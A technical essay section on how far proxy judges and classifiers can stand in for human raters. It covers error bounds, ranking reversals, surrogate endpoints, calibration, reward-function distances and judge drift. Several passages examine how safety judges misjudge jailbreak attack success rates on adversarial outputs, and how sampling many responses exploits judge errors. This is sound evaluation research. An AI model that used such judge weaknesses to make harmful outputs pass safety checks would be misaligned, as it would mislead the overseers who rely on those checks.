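Here e is the expected error and α is a constant of at least 1. For yes/no classification α is 1, which gives the ordinary triangle inequality. For squared error α is 2, because 2a² + 2b² − (a + b)² = (a − b)², which is never negative. The example above reaches this limit exactly. The ordinary triangle inequality does hold for the square root of the average squared error. Crammer and colleagues use the term "disparity" instead of "distance" because some of the losses they cover are not formal distances.

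KL divergence violates the triangle inequality more badly. Suppose half of raters call a comment toxic, the proxy predicts 10%, and the system predicts 1%. The divergence is 0.51 nats from people to the proxy and 0.14 from the proxy to the system, but 1.61 from people to the system, about two and a half times the sum. More extreme probabilities can make this ratio arbitrarily large, so no fixed α works for all distributions. *Total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes, always satisfies the inequality. In this example, the corresponding distances are 0.40, 0.09 and 0.49, so the first two add up exactly to the third.

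Correlations are the most tempting case, because two high correlations seem to imply a third. If a system's ratings have correlation a with the proxy's, and the proxy's have correlation b with people's, the system's correlation with people is only certain to be at least

a × b − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If the system's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with the model's, and the model's have a correlation of 0.8 with people's, the correlation between the system's ratings and people's is only guaranteed to be at least 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. If both correlations are 0.7, the minimum is −0.02, so the system's ratings could be unrelated to people's or slightly opposed to them. These minimums follow from the triangle inequality, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle and the angle between the system's ratings and people's can be as large as the sum of the other two. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds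 to about 37 degrees. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to just over 45, so two such angles can add up to more than 90 degrees, where the cosine is negative. In the study of human-rights cases described earlier, GPT-5.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with the students' average. A system whose ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with GPT-5.5's could still have a slightly negative correlation with the students'.

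Cohen's kappa also doesn't support the triangle-inequality argument. Suppose people call 10 of 100 responses unsafe, the system flags a different 10, and the proxy flags all 20. The proxy's kappa is 0.62 with both the system and people, yet the system found none of the responses that people called unsafe, and its kappa with them is −0.11. The raw disagreement rates do satisfy the triangle inequality: the proxy disagrees with the system on 10% of responses and with people on 10%, and the system disagrees with people on 20%. Kappa often describes a single proxy better, but an evaluator who wants to link two comparisons needs the raw rates.

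### The same items

The derivation compares f, p and h text by text, so both distances must be measured on the same texts, or at least on random samples from the same pool. Suppose a proxy is wrong on 5% of ordinary comments and 30% of borderline ones, and a benchmark contains only borderline ones. If a system differs from the proxy's labels on 10% of the benchmark, adding the proxy's 5% error on ordinary comments gives an upper limit of 15% on the system's true error, but the correct limit is 40%, because the proxy is wrong on 30% of the benchmark.

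Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the price of changing the items. Applied to a proxy, their first theorem reads:

error on the benchmark ≤ error on the validation set + d₁ + difference in labelling

The term d₁ is twice the total variation between the two collections of texts. The last term measures how much the two sets of human labels would differ on the same texts, for example because the raters had different instructions. The bound is hard to use in practice because a finite sample can't give an accurate estimate of d₁ for arbitrary distributions, and because d₁ can be as large as 2, which easily pushes the bound past 100%. Ben-David and colleagues replace d₁ with a narrower measure that unlabelled samples can estimate. This requires a limited class of classifiers and adds a term for the error of the best single classifier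 on both collections, so the bound is uninformative if no classifier in the class does well on both.

When the proxy grades what systems write, each system produces its own texts, so the proxy's error has to be measured on those texts. Whether an error rate measured on last year's systems also holds for this year's is an empirical question.

### How large a lead has to be

Learning theorists have used the triangle inequality for a less demanding purpose than benchmarking. Crammer and colleagues imagined a company that wants to predict which websites each user will find interesting but has little data on any one user, so it borrows data from users with similar tastes. Their bound on the error of yes/no predictions is the sum of the best available classifier's error, twice the average disparity between the borrowed data and the target user's, and a term that shrinks as the data grow. The disparity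 is doubled because the proof applies the triangle inequality twice, once to go from the target user to the similar users and once to go back. The researchers acknowledge that the bound can be loose, but it can still guide the choice of how many similar users to include.

A benchmark publishes the numbers themselves, and often a ranking, so a loose limit is much more of a problem. Suppose that, against the same answer key, one system has an error of 8% and another 10%, and the key is wrong on 15% of texts. The first system's true error is then between 7% and 23%, and the second's between 5% and 25%. Either could be better. For the order to be certain, the worse system's lowest possible error must be above the better system's highest, which requires

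d(f₂,p) − d(f₁,p) > 2 × d(p,h)

With a proxy error of 15%, this means a lead of more than 30 points.

The same threshold applies when the proxy grades outputs. As before, let P and H be a system's average proxy and human scores. Their difference is the average of p − h over all outputs. Positive and negative differences can cancel in that average, so its size is at most the average of |p − h|, which for yes/no verdicts is the share of disagreements. If r is the agreement rate, then

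|P − H| ≤ 1 − r

A proxy with agreement rate r on each of two systems can misstate their scores in opposite directions, so it is certain to rank them correctly only if their scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) derives this rule and notes that it is strict. At 85% agreement, the figure for GPT-4 and human experts in 2023, the lead must be more than 30 points. Leading systems often differ by only a few points, and being certain of a two-point lead would require more than 99% agreement on each system.

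Dorner and colleagues also show when the worst case is possible. Proxy bias reaches its limit when all the errors go in one direction, which requires enough outputs that the proxy can get wrong in that direction. If the proxy agrees with people on 85% of outputs, a system that people pass on 95% of outputs can gain at most 5 points from wrongful passes but can lose 15 from wrongful fails. At the same agreement rate, a system with a true score of 60% could receive 75%, while one with a true score of 89% could receive 74%.

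### A judge whose errors nearly all go one way

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a judge whose errors were close to the worst case, in which they are all one-sided. The paper tests a defense that helps audio-language models, which accept spoken questions, refuse harmful requests. A judge model decided whether each response complied with the request, and the attack success rate was the share that did. To check the judge, annotators labelled 500 responses from five models without knowing which model or defense had produced them.

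| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge and the annotators agreed on 454 responses, or 90.8%, with a kappa of 0.81, which is good by the usual standards. But the judge labeled 45.2% of responses unsafe, while the annotators labeled 37.2% unsafe. That is a bias of 8 points, and the largest bias possible at this agreement rate is 9.2. In the 43 wrongly flagged responses, the model had begun with a clear refusal, then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative. Lin and colleagues think the judge flagged these responses because of their topic and missed the refusal.

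At an agreement rate of 90.8%, the difference between two judged rates must exceed 18.4 points to rule out judge error as the full explanation. On Qwen2-Audio, the defense reduced the judged attack success rate from 51.6% to 10.8%, far more than judge error could explain, provided the agreement rate is about the same with and without the defense. On Voxtral-Mini-3B, the rate fell only from 34% to 30%, and judge error could explain the whole drop.

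Lin and colleagues reason that the judge errs towards "unsafe", so the reported rates are upper limits and the defense's benefit is, if anything, understated. The first conclusion is nearly right, since the judge missed only three unsafe responses. The second also requires the judge to overcount at least as much with the defense as without it. This is plausible, because the responses it wrongly flags are refusals and a defended model refuses more often. But the 500 labels pool defended and undefended responses, so they can't confirm it. If the judge overcounted by 10 points on the undefended Voxtral and by 4 on the defended one, the true unsafe rate would have risen from 24% to 26% with the defense.

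If we know that a proxy's errors are all overcounts, for every system, the lead needed to guarantee a ranking halves, from 2(1 − r) to 1 − r. For this judge that would be about 9 points, which is still more than the change on Voxtral.

### When the better system scores lower

The 2(1 − r) rule describes what could happen. Dorner and colleagues also prove that a proxy must rank systems in the exact reverse of their true order if the systems answer yes/no questions, the proxy supplies the answer key, and every system is right on every question the proxy gets right.

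Suppose a proxy's answers serve as the key for 100 questions, and 80 of them are right. Two systems with true accuracies of 85% and 95% answer the same questions, and both match the key on those 80. The key is wrong on the other 20, so a system can match it there only by also being wrong. The 85% system is wrong on 15 of these 20 questions, and the 95% system is wrong on 5.

| | True accuracy | Matches where the key is right | Matches where the key is wrong | Published score |
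|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 85% | 80 | 15 | 95% |
| System B | 95% | 80 | 5 | 85% |

In general, the published score is the proxy's accuracy plus the system's error rate, so each improvement in the system lowers its score. A perfect system would get 80%, the lowest score possible here. With four answer options, a system and a proxy that are both wrong may choose different wrong answers. If they choose the same one in a third of those cases, the scores become 85% and about 82%, so the gap is smaller but the more accurate system still scores lower.

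Real systems won't meet this condition exactly, but a milder version is enough. On yes/no questions, each extra correct answer raises the published score if the key is right on that question and lowers it if the key is wrong. A better system therefore scores lower whenever more than half of its net improvement comes from questions that the key gets wrong. This becomes more likely as systems improve, because once a system is right on nearly everything that the key gets right, almost all further improvement has to come from questions that the key gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues also cite earlier research on real classifiers, which found that a more accurate classifier mostly gets the same items right as a less accurate one, plus some more.

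They tested the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They used GPT-4's answers, 84% of them correct, as the key to score Claude Sonnet and two imaginary systems, made by correcting enough of Claude's wrong answers to raise its accuracy by 5 or 10 points. The more accurate systems ranked lower. In a more realistic test, Llama-3-70B, with 79% accuracy, supplied the key for the ten models that led an MMLU leaderboard in July 2024. The resulting order was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed. Llama was one of the ten, so it scored 100% against its own answers.

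These models are long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any proxy that is weaker than the systems it scores. A more serious limitation is that MMLU questions have official answers, so judging an answer is as hard as giving one. Many alignment benchmarks instead use a proxy to grade finished text, which can be easier than writing it. For example, a judge may recognize a tactful refusal that it couldn't write. When a proxy grades outputs, the order reverses only if its bias falls by more than true quality rises, and whether that happens depends on the judge and the task. Dorner and colleagues note that judges on MT-Bench did not consistently preserve the human ranking of the best models.

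A much less accurate proxy can rank systems almost perfectly. In a further test on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used an artificial judge that gave the correct answer 60% of the time and a random wrong answer otherwise. The rankings were almost unchanged. A system with true accuracy H scores on average

0.6 × H + (0.4 / 3) × (1 − H) = 0.13 + 0.47 × H

against such a key. Gaps between systems shrink by about half, so the benchmark needs more questions to detect them, but the order stays the same. GPT-4's key was 24 points more accurate and produced a worse ranking, because its mistakes resembled those of the systems it was scoring. An agreement rate alone can't distinguish these cases.

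### Chains of proxies

The human labels in a benchmark are often a substitute for the judgments it is meant to measure. A benchmark may be meant to report what experts would say but use labels from crowd workers instead. A large judge may then be trained on those labels, and a small, cheap judge trained to copy the large one. Each step raises the upper bound on how often the final judge can differ from the experts. If the crowd differs from the experts on 8% of items, the large judge differs from the crowd on 10%, and the small judge differs from the large one on 6%, then the small judge may differ from the experts on up to 24%. If the errors are independent and the labels are yes/no, the figure is about 20%, because some errors cancel. It could be zero if all the errors happened to cancel.

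Dorner and colleagues stress that their results apply to crowd workers as well as language models. The crowd's majority verdict is also a biased proxy if it doesn't reliably match the intended standard. The experiments of Gao and colleagues compare proxy models with a gold model, but they don't measure how closely the gold model matches people's judgments.

For measures that are not distances, the guarantee weakens with each added link. For squared error, the factor of 2 becomes 3 with three links and 4 with four. Three correlations of 0.9 in a row guarantee a correlation of only 0.22 between the two ends, and three of 0.8 allow one as low as −0.35. Evaluators can avoid the chain by having experts label a few hundred items that the small judge has also labelled, which gives a direct estimate of the judge's error.

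### Distances between reward functions

The argument Gleave and colleagues proposed for benchmarks applies to whole reward functions rather than single verdicts. The standard way to test a learned reward function is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. This takes a lot of compute and can miss errors in the reward function. If a user prefers A to B to C, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, a trained agent will still choose A. It will wrongly choose C over B only when A is unavailable.

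Reward functions are hard to compare directly because two that look different can still encourage the same behavior. For example, doubling every reward does not change which actions are best. Neither does *potential shaping*, which adds reward when an agent moves closer to a goal and subtracts reward when it moves away, so that the adjustments cancel out. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen collection of steps, called the *coverage distribution*. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike the correlation itself, obeys the triangle inequality.

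The researchers prove that a small EPIC distance limits *regret*, the reward an agent loses by optimizing the wrong function. Let A be the true reward function and B the learned one. Then

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖A‖ × EPIC(A,B) / (1 − γ)

where ‖A‖ is the overall size of the true rewards and γ is the discount rate, which determines how much future rewards count. K depends on coverage. It must be large enough that K times the coverage probability of each step is at least the probability that an optimized agent takes that step at any given time. If optimized agents take steps that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and there is no guarantee. Even with full coverage the bound can be very loose. With 10 states, 4 actions, uniform coverage and γ = 0.99, K can be as high as 400, and the multiplier in front of ‖A‖ × EPIC(A,B) is then 640,000.

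An experiment in a simulated maze, where an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal, shows why coverage matters. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward except near a spot across the wall from the agent and away from the best path to the goal, where it gave a higher reward than the goal did. They measured Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward on steps from random movement, an expert and a mixture of the two, and compared it with a reward learned by regression. They then trained agents on each reward and scored them on the true one, with higher (less negative) scores being better.

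| Reward used for training | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | Agent's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | −5.2 |
| Learned by regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On the expert's steps, Mirage was almost indistinguishable from the true reward, because the expert never went near the false goal. But an agent trained on Mirage did very badly. The difference showed up only on the mixture, which included steps around the wall and away from the goal. The same-items premise matters here too, because a distance measured on well-behaved examples may not hold in the situations that optimization leads to.

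Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, a group that includes Gleave, argue that the EPIC guarantee is insufficient even with good coverage. Their objection concerns the term ‖A‖. Suppose an agent earns about 1,000 points whatever it does, and its choices affect only the last point. Losing that point is the worst possible result, but it looks negligible beside the size of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues prefer to compare regret with the range between the best and worst scores an agent could get. They call a distance *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever B scores one policy (a way of acting) at least as high as another, choosing it costs at most

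U × (best score under A − worst score under A) × distance(A,B)

EPIC is not sound in this sense, because ‖A‖ can grow without bound while the range shrinks towards zero. EPIC also gives no lower bound on regret. Two reward functions can rank all policies identically in every environment and still have a positive EPIC distance, so a large distance doesn't prove that a learned reward is bad.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that gives both limits. A STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way, and any other distance that gives both limits can differ from it only by bounded factors. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the comparable STARC distance. The drawback is that STARC depends on how the environment responds to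 actions, while EPIC was designed to work without that information.

STARC distances are also hard to estimate accurately in larger settings. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with an equivalent, reshaped version. The correct distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. They attribute the error to noise, which can only raise the estimate. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but a benchmark that had to add an ε of 0.90 to every distance could report little useful information.

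## Whether a proxy checked on some systems is valid for others

Developers usually check a judge against human raters once, on outputs from the systems they have at the time. They then use it on later systems whose outputs those raters never saw. This works only if the relation between the judge's scores and human scores also holds for the new systems, a property known as *transport*. Transport can fail even when the prompts stay the same, because a new system writes different answers.

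### Surrogate endpoints

Medical statisticians have studied this problem since the 1980s. Counting deaths in a trial of a heart drug might take years, so researchers often measure something quicker, such as irregular heartbeats. The quicker measure is called a *surrogate endpoint*, and deaths are the true endpoint. In a benchmark, the evaluated system corresponds to the drug, the proxy score p to the surrogate, and the human score h to the true endpoint.

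*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a case where a proxy failed badly. Patients with more ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat, were more likely to die of heart disease. A new drug reduced arrhythmias and was approved, but in follow-up trials it significantly raised the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves a surrogate, or proxy, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated and, according to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), even when the surrogate is known to have a beneficial causal effect on the outcome.

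In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard that a surrogate should meet. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, the surrogate must predict the outcome and must also capture all of the outcome's dependence on treatment. In a benchmark, *Prentice's criterion* becomes

Pr(h | p, system) = Pr(h | p)

Once we know an answer's proxy score, knowing which system wrote it should tell us nothing more about what people would think of it. Arrhythmia counts failed this test for the heart drug, because patients with equally few arrhythmias were not equally safe with and without the drug. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the test "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard".

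Economists use a related method to predict slow outcomes, such as whether a change to a website will keep its customers for years. They use historical data to estimate the average long-term outcome Y for each combination of short-term measurements S and background facts X. They then average this estimate, E[Y | S, X], called the *surrogate index*, over each group in a short experiment. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions. The experiment must be properly randomized, Prentice's criterion must hold given S and X (surrogacy), and the relation in the historical data must also hold in the experiment (comparability). The paradox can occur here too. A change could raise short-term engagement and lower long-term retention, as described in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024).

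Judges differ from medical surrogates in two ways. First, doctors may have a biological reason to trust a surrogate, because it lies on the path from the drug to the patient's survival. A judge's score has no such role. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) treats it as a second measurement of the same text, so only data can show that it tracks the human rating. Second, those data are much easier to get. Raters can score a new system's answers within days, whereas a trial may have to wait years for its true endpoint. Developers can therefore test transport, which medical researchers often have to assume.

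### A judge that rewards length

A hypothetical judge gives every answer 3 points, plus 3 if the answer is good and another 3 if it is long. People care only whether the answer is good. System A writes both short and long answers, and its successor, system B, writes only long ones.

| Type of answer | Judge's score | Acceptable to people | Answers from A | Answers from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and poor | 3 | No | 30 | 0 |
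| Short and good | 6 | Yes | 36 | 0 |
| Long and poor | 6 | No | 4 | 40 |
| Long and good | 9 | Yes | 30 | 60 |
| **Average judge score** | | | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| **Share acceptable** | | | 66% | 60% |

The judge rates B well above A, although people find fewer of B's answers acceptable. This is the surrogate paradox. The usual checks would miss it because the judge's scores correlate with the human verdicts within each system, at 0.82 for A and 1 for B. The correlation for B is perfect because all its answers are long and the judge separates good from poor perfectly. The error appears only when we compare the two systems. Medical statisticians likewise distinguish a surrogate that predicts how individual patients fare from one that predicts treatment effects from trial to trial. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls the second kind "trial-level" surrogacy.

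*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Translated to judges, they are:

1. Within each system, answers with higher judge scores are at least as likely to be acceptable.
2. The new system is at least as likely as the old one to exceed any given judge score.
3. At every judge score, the new system's answers are at least as good as the old system's.

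Systems A and B meet the first two conditions. They fail the third at a score of 6, where 36 of A's 40 answers are acceptable and none of B's are. An evaluator with no human labels for B could confirm the second condition but not the third.

Recent judges seem much less biased toward length than this one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found correlations of only 0.03 to 0.11 between a sentence's length and its grade across seven judges. But they also found a weakness that could make a judge checked on some systems invalid for others, even without length bias. They edited scientific claims so that, according to human annotators, the claims went further than the evidence. At a setting where the judges kept their verdict on about 95% of harmless edits, they changed it on only 32% of the edits that overstated the evidence, and on 21% of those that did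 so by removing a hedge such as "may". If a new system states the same findings more confidently than its predecessor, people may mark it down while such a judge gives it the same score.

### The condition for a correct average

An evaluator can try to remove a judge's bias by *calibrating* it, which means converting each judge score into the human score that usually goes with it. Using human labels for system A, a judge score of 3 becomes 0, a 6 becomes 0.9 (36 of 40) and a 9 becomes 1. Let f(p) be the converted score. The *residual*, h − f(p), is what the conversion gets wrong on one answer. For any system,

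average of h = average of f(p) + average of h − f(p)

By algebra, the calibrated average is correct exactly when the mean residual is zero. In the example, calibrating on A makes A's average correct, but it gives B a score of 0.96 (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1). The human score for B is 0.60, so the mean residual is −0.36.

A mean residual of zero is much easier to achieve than Prentice's criterion, which requires the conversion to be right at every score. Suppose calibration shows that 60% of answers scoring 5 and 90% of answers scoring 8 are acceptable. A new system produces equal numbers of answers with each score, but the true rates for its answers are 70% and 80%. The predicted and true averages are both 75%, so a benchmark would report the right number. But a developer who released only the answers scoring 8 would expect 90% of them to be acceptable and get 80%. If every answer from the next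 version scored 8 and 80% were acceptable, the benchmark would overrate that version by 10 percentage points.

Ranking systems is a little easier, because an error that two systems share cancels when they are compared. If both have a residual of −0.1, they still come out in the right order. As with uncalibrated scores, the order changes only when the two errors differ by more than the true gap between their scores.

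An evaluator can also calibrate on more than the judge's score, such as the length of the answer. If the conversion for system A includes length, a score of 6 becomes 1 for short answers and 0 for long ones, and the prediction for B is exactly right. But long, poor answers are common in B and make up only 4% of A's answers, so a sample of 25 human labels from A would include none about a third of the time.

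### One calibration for five systems

Landesberg and Narayan tested this approach on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five systems answered all of them: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a modified system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system designed to give confusing, low-quality answers. GPT-4.1 nano judged every answer. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided the scores treated as ground truth, on a scale from 0 to 1.

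The researchers fitted the conversion to a small share of GPT-5's scores for the first system, using a curve that never fell as the judge's score rose. One version also accounted for answer length. They repeated the test with different sample sizes and shares of GPT-5 labels and counted how often the resulting scores put two systems in the right order.

| | Pairs in the right order | Typical error in a system's score |
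|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Calibrated on the score | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Calibrated on score and length | 94.4% | 0.026 |

With all the prompts and GPT-5 labels for 5% of them, the last method reached 99%. Raw judge scores did almost as well here as calibrated ones, although Landesberg and Narayan warn that raw scores can invert rankings entirely. The five systems make only ten pairs, and one pair is the same model run twice. A method that ordered the other nine correctly and guessed on that one would average 95%.

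Calibration did far more for the scores themselves. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but in 50 repetitions the intervals around the raw scores never did. These intervals account only for error from sampling prompts. With 5,000 prompts, they extend at most 1.4 points either side on a 100-point scale, while the raw scores were typically off by about 8. Using more prompts narrows the intervals but doesn't correct that error. Calibrated intervals that also accounted for error in the conversion contained the true value about 95% of the time, excluding the deliberately unhelpful system, for which the conversion was known to fail.

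To find such failures, Landesberg and Narayan tested whether each new system's mean residual was zero. Three systems passed. The unhelpful one had a mean residual of −0.31, so its calibrated score was far too high, and the method did not report a score for it. The error did not change the ranking, because the system still came last. Landesberg and Narayan give its corrected score as about 0.48, against roughly 0.75 for the others, but 0.48 is probably the score before correction and the true one is nearer 0.17. If 0.48 were the corrected score, the uncorrected score would be 0.79, and the system would have ranked first before correction, which their ranking results rule out.

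The test can easily detect a shift of 0.31, but the differences between leading systems are much smaller. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. If residuals typically vary by 0.2 between answers, 100 labels measure their mean to within about 0.04, so a system could pass with a score several hundredths too high. The three systems that passed were all Llama models, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the proxy is valid for a different model family.

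The larger problem is GPT-5's role. The paper calls it the "oracle", but it is a learned proxy too, so this is another gold-model experiment like that of Gao and colleagues. The distance from the calibrated judge to people has two parts:

human score − calibrated score = (human score − GPT-5's score) + (GPT-5's score − calibrated score)

The test measures only the second part. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano, both from OpenAI, overrated the same kind of answer to the same degree, the residual would be zero and the test would miss the bias. Landesberg and Narayan say that human raters or business results would normally take GPT-5's place, and they treat the choice of standard as out of scope. In a separate experiment, automatic tests determined whether short programs were correct. GPT-4o-mini, judging its own programs, had a mean residual of −0.065. This is a better example of the biases evaluators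 need to catch, because it is small and comes from an ordinary system.

### Safety judges on responses that look harmful

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses human labels to test whether a judge's validity carries over to adversarial safety testing, where this is especially doubtful. Safety researchers try to get harmful answers out of a model and use a judge to measure the attack success rate. Developers generally validate these judges on ordinary model outputs, but adversarial methods can produce garbled or evasive text that looks quite different.

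The study put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, to four open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It used five methods, from asking directly to automated searches, some of them guided by a judge's scores. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The study compared these labels with the verdicts of four safety judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

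Accuracy depended on the method, the model and the topic, and these factors interacted. On direct requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The researchers also measured AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one (1 is perfect, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing). JailJudge's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the method. The researchers conclude that safety judges perform "on average only slightly better than a random coin-flip" in adversarial evaluations.

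That conclusion depends heavily on which responses people labelled. Most attempts fail, so to save effort the researchers first ran another judge, StrongREJECT, and sent annotators only the responses it flagged as harmful. Annotators judged 1,437 of these (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. (The paper swaps these two percentages.) To measure accuracy, the researchers then drew a set of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful.

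With balancing, a judge that flags everything has an accuracy of 50%, but the AUROC is unaffected. The screening affects both measures because it removed the plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right, and kept the harmless responses that one judge had already wrongly flagged. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 responses, StrongREJECT clears 9,000, all of them plain refusals, and flags 1,000, of which 220 are harmful. A second judge is right on 99% of the plain refusals but only 57% of the flagged responses, with the same accuracy on harmful and harmless ones. Its accuracy over all 10,000 is about 95%.

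Yet this judge would still badly distort an attack success rate. It flags about 550 responses, only 125 of which are harmful, so the reported rate is 5.5% when the true rate is 2.2%. "Coin flip" is a misleading description of how the judges would do on all outputs, but errors on the doubtful responses largely determine the numbers that safety researchers publish. In one comparison, a method that draws a very large number of responses had the highest success rate under the judge. It fell to last place once the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed. Drawing more responses is a form of optimization pressure that gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

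The study recommends collecting several flagged responses to a request before declaring success. If 22% of flagged responses are harmful and errors are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five is harmful. The errors are probably not independent, because whatever caused the judge to misclassify one response to a request may well recur in the next.

Different judges also made the same mistakes. On several requests they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. At least three of the four judges were wrong on 971 of the 2,746 balanced responses. If each judge had been right 57% of the time and erred independently, that number would have been about 590. One judge with an overall accuracy of 54% was right only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong. Taking a majority vote or averaging the scores therefore helped little. Annotator mistakes could explain some of the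 971 cases, but a check of 90 labels found 95% agreement, and a 5% error rate would account for at most about 140 of them.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the annotators defined harm. They counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A judge looking for usable harmful content would disagree with them on such responses without misreading them. All four judges also date from 2024 and are much weaker than the models that now grade transcripts for system cards. The study shows that these judges' high agreement on ordinary outputs did not carry over to harder ones. Measuring how often current judges fail in the same way would require a new set of human labels.

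### Better systems, same judge

A judge can also gradually become less accurate as the systems it scores improve. The clearest measurement concerns GenEval, a 2023 benchmark that tests whether image generators draw what a prompt asks for, such as four objects or a red one beside a blue one. Its judge is a pair of older vision models, one that locates objects and one that identifies colors. At its release, it agreed with people on 83% of images. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human annotations of images from eight generators released over several years. The first two columns of numbers below show their results without prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands the prompt before the generator receives it.

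| Image generator | Correct according to people | GenEval score | Score with a constant 15% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6% | 53.5% | 54.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2% | 69.8% | 67.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0% | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1% | 62.9% | 66.2% |
| Bagel | 87.7% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
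| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 81.4% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 75.4% | 80.2% |

GenEval's scores were about 2 points above human judgment for the oldest generator and 17.7 points below it for Gemini, while papers using GenEval often claim gains of 2 or 3 points. The benchmark was also nearly saturated, but its scores didn't show this. With prompt rewriting, people judged at least 94.8% of images correct for each of Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini, while GenEval scored them between 79.6% and 87.2%.

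Kamath and colleagues call this *benchmark drift* and attribute it to changes in the images, which the old vision models handle less and less well. The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation for much of the gap. It assumes that the judge always fails 15% of correct images and passes 15% of incorrect ones, an error rate chosen to fit the data. A generator with a true score of H then gets

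0.85 × H + 0.15 × (1 − H)

When fewer than half the images are correct, the judge wrongly passes more images than it wrongly fails, so the score is too high. The score is too low when nearly all are correct, because few images can be wrongly passed. Predictions that assume the judge agrees with people 85% of the time throughout are within 5 points of every actual score. So the bias could have grown this much even if the judge's accuracy had fallen only slightly or not at all.

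But a constant error rate can't change the order of the generators, and the order did change. People ranked Gemini first, while GenEval ranked it third, behind Bagel, which people rated 5 points lower. The judge must have failed Gemini's correct images more often than Bagel's, so checking it on one of these generators would not have shown how accurate it was on the other. A simple correlation would not have revealed the problem. GenEval and human scores have a correlation of 0.98 across the eight generators because the old generators score so much lower than the new ones on both.

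The example also shows that one relation between the judge's verdicts and correctness can hold across generators when another doesn't. With constant error rates, the judge passes 85% of correct images from every generator. But the share of passed images that are correct, which calibration estimates, rises from 81% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 99% for Gemini. Landesberg and Narayan observed the same effect when they varied the share of positive labels in a calibration sample from 30% to 70%, although the true share was about 51%. The calibrated estimate moved from 0.14 too low to 0.14 too high, while an estimate based on error rates barely moved.

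Replacing the old judge with a modern one only postpones the problem. Kamath and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen's vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025, as judges on a new, harder set of prompts. Each was good at judging images from generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones. The decline was in AUROC, which doesn't depend on how many images are correct, so the arithmetic that explains much of GenEval's bias can't explain it. Newer generators may make subtler mistakes that are harder for any judge to spot. Asking about each object, color and position separately reduced the decline, but the researchers don't expect this to work forever.

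Evaluators who notice drift may also check one proxy with another. *EPIC* (2026), an image-generation paper unrelated to the reward distance of the same name, used GPT-5.5 to review 227 images that GenEval had marked incorrect. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. That fits the human results, but GPT-5.5 could have its own biases. The review also covered only images that GenEval had rejected, so it can't show how many incorrect images GenEval had accepted.

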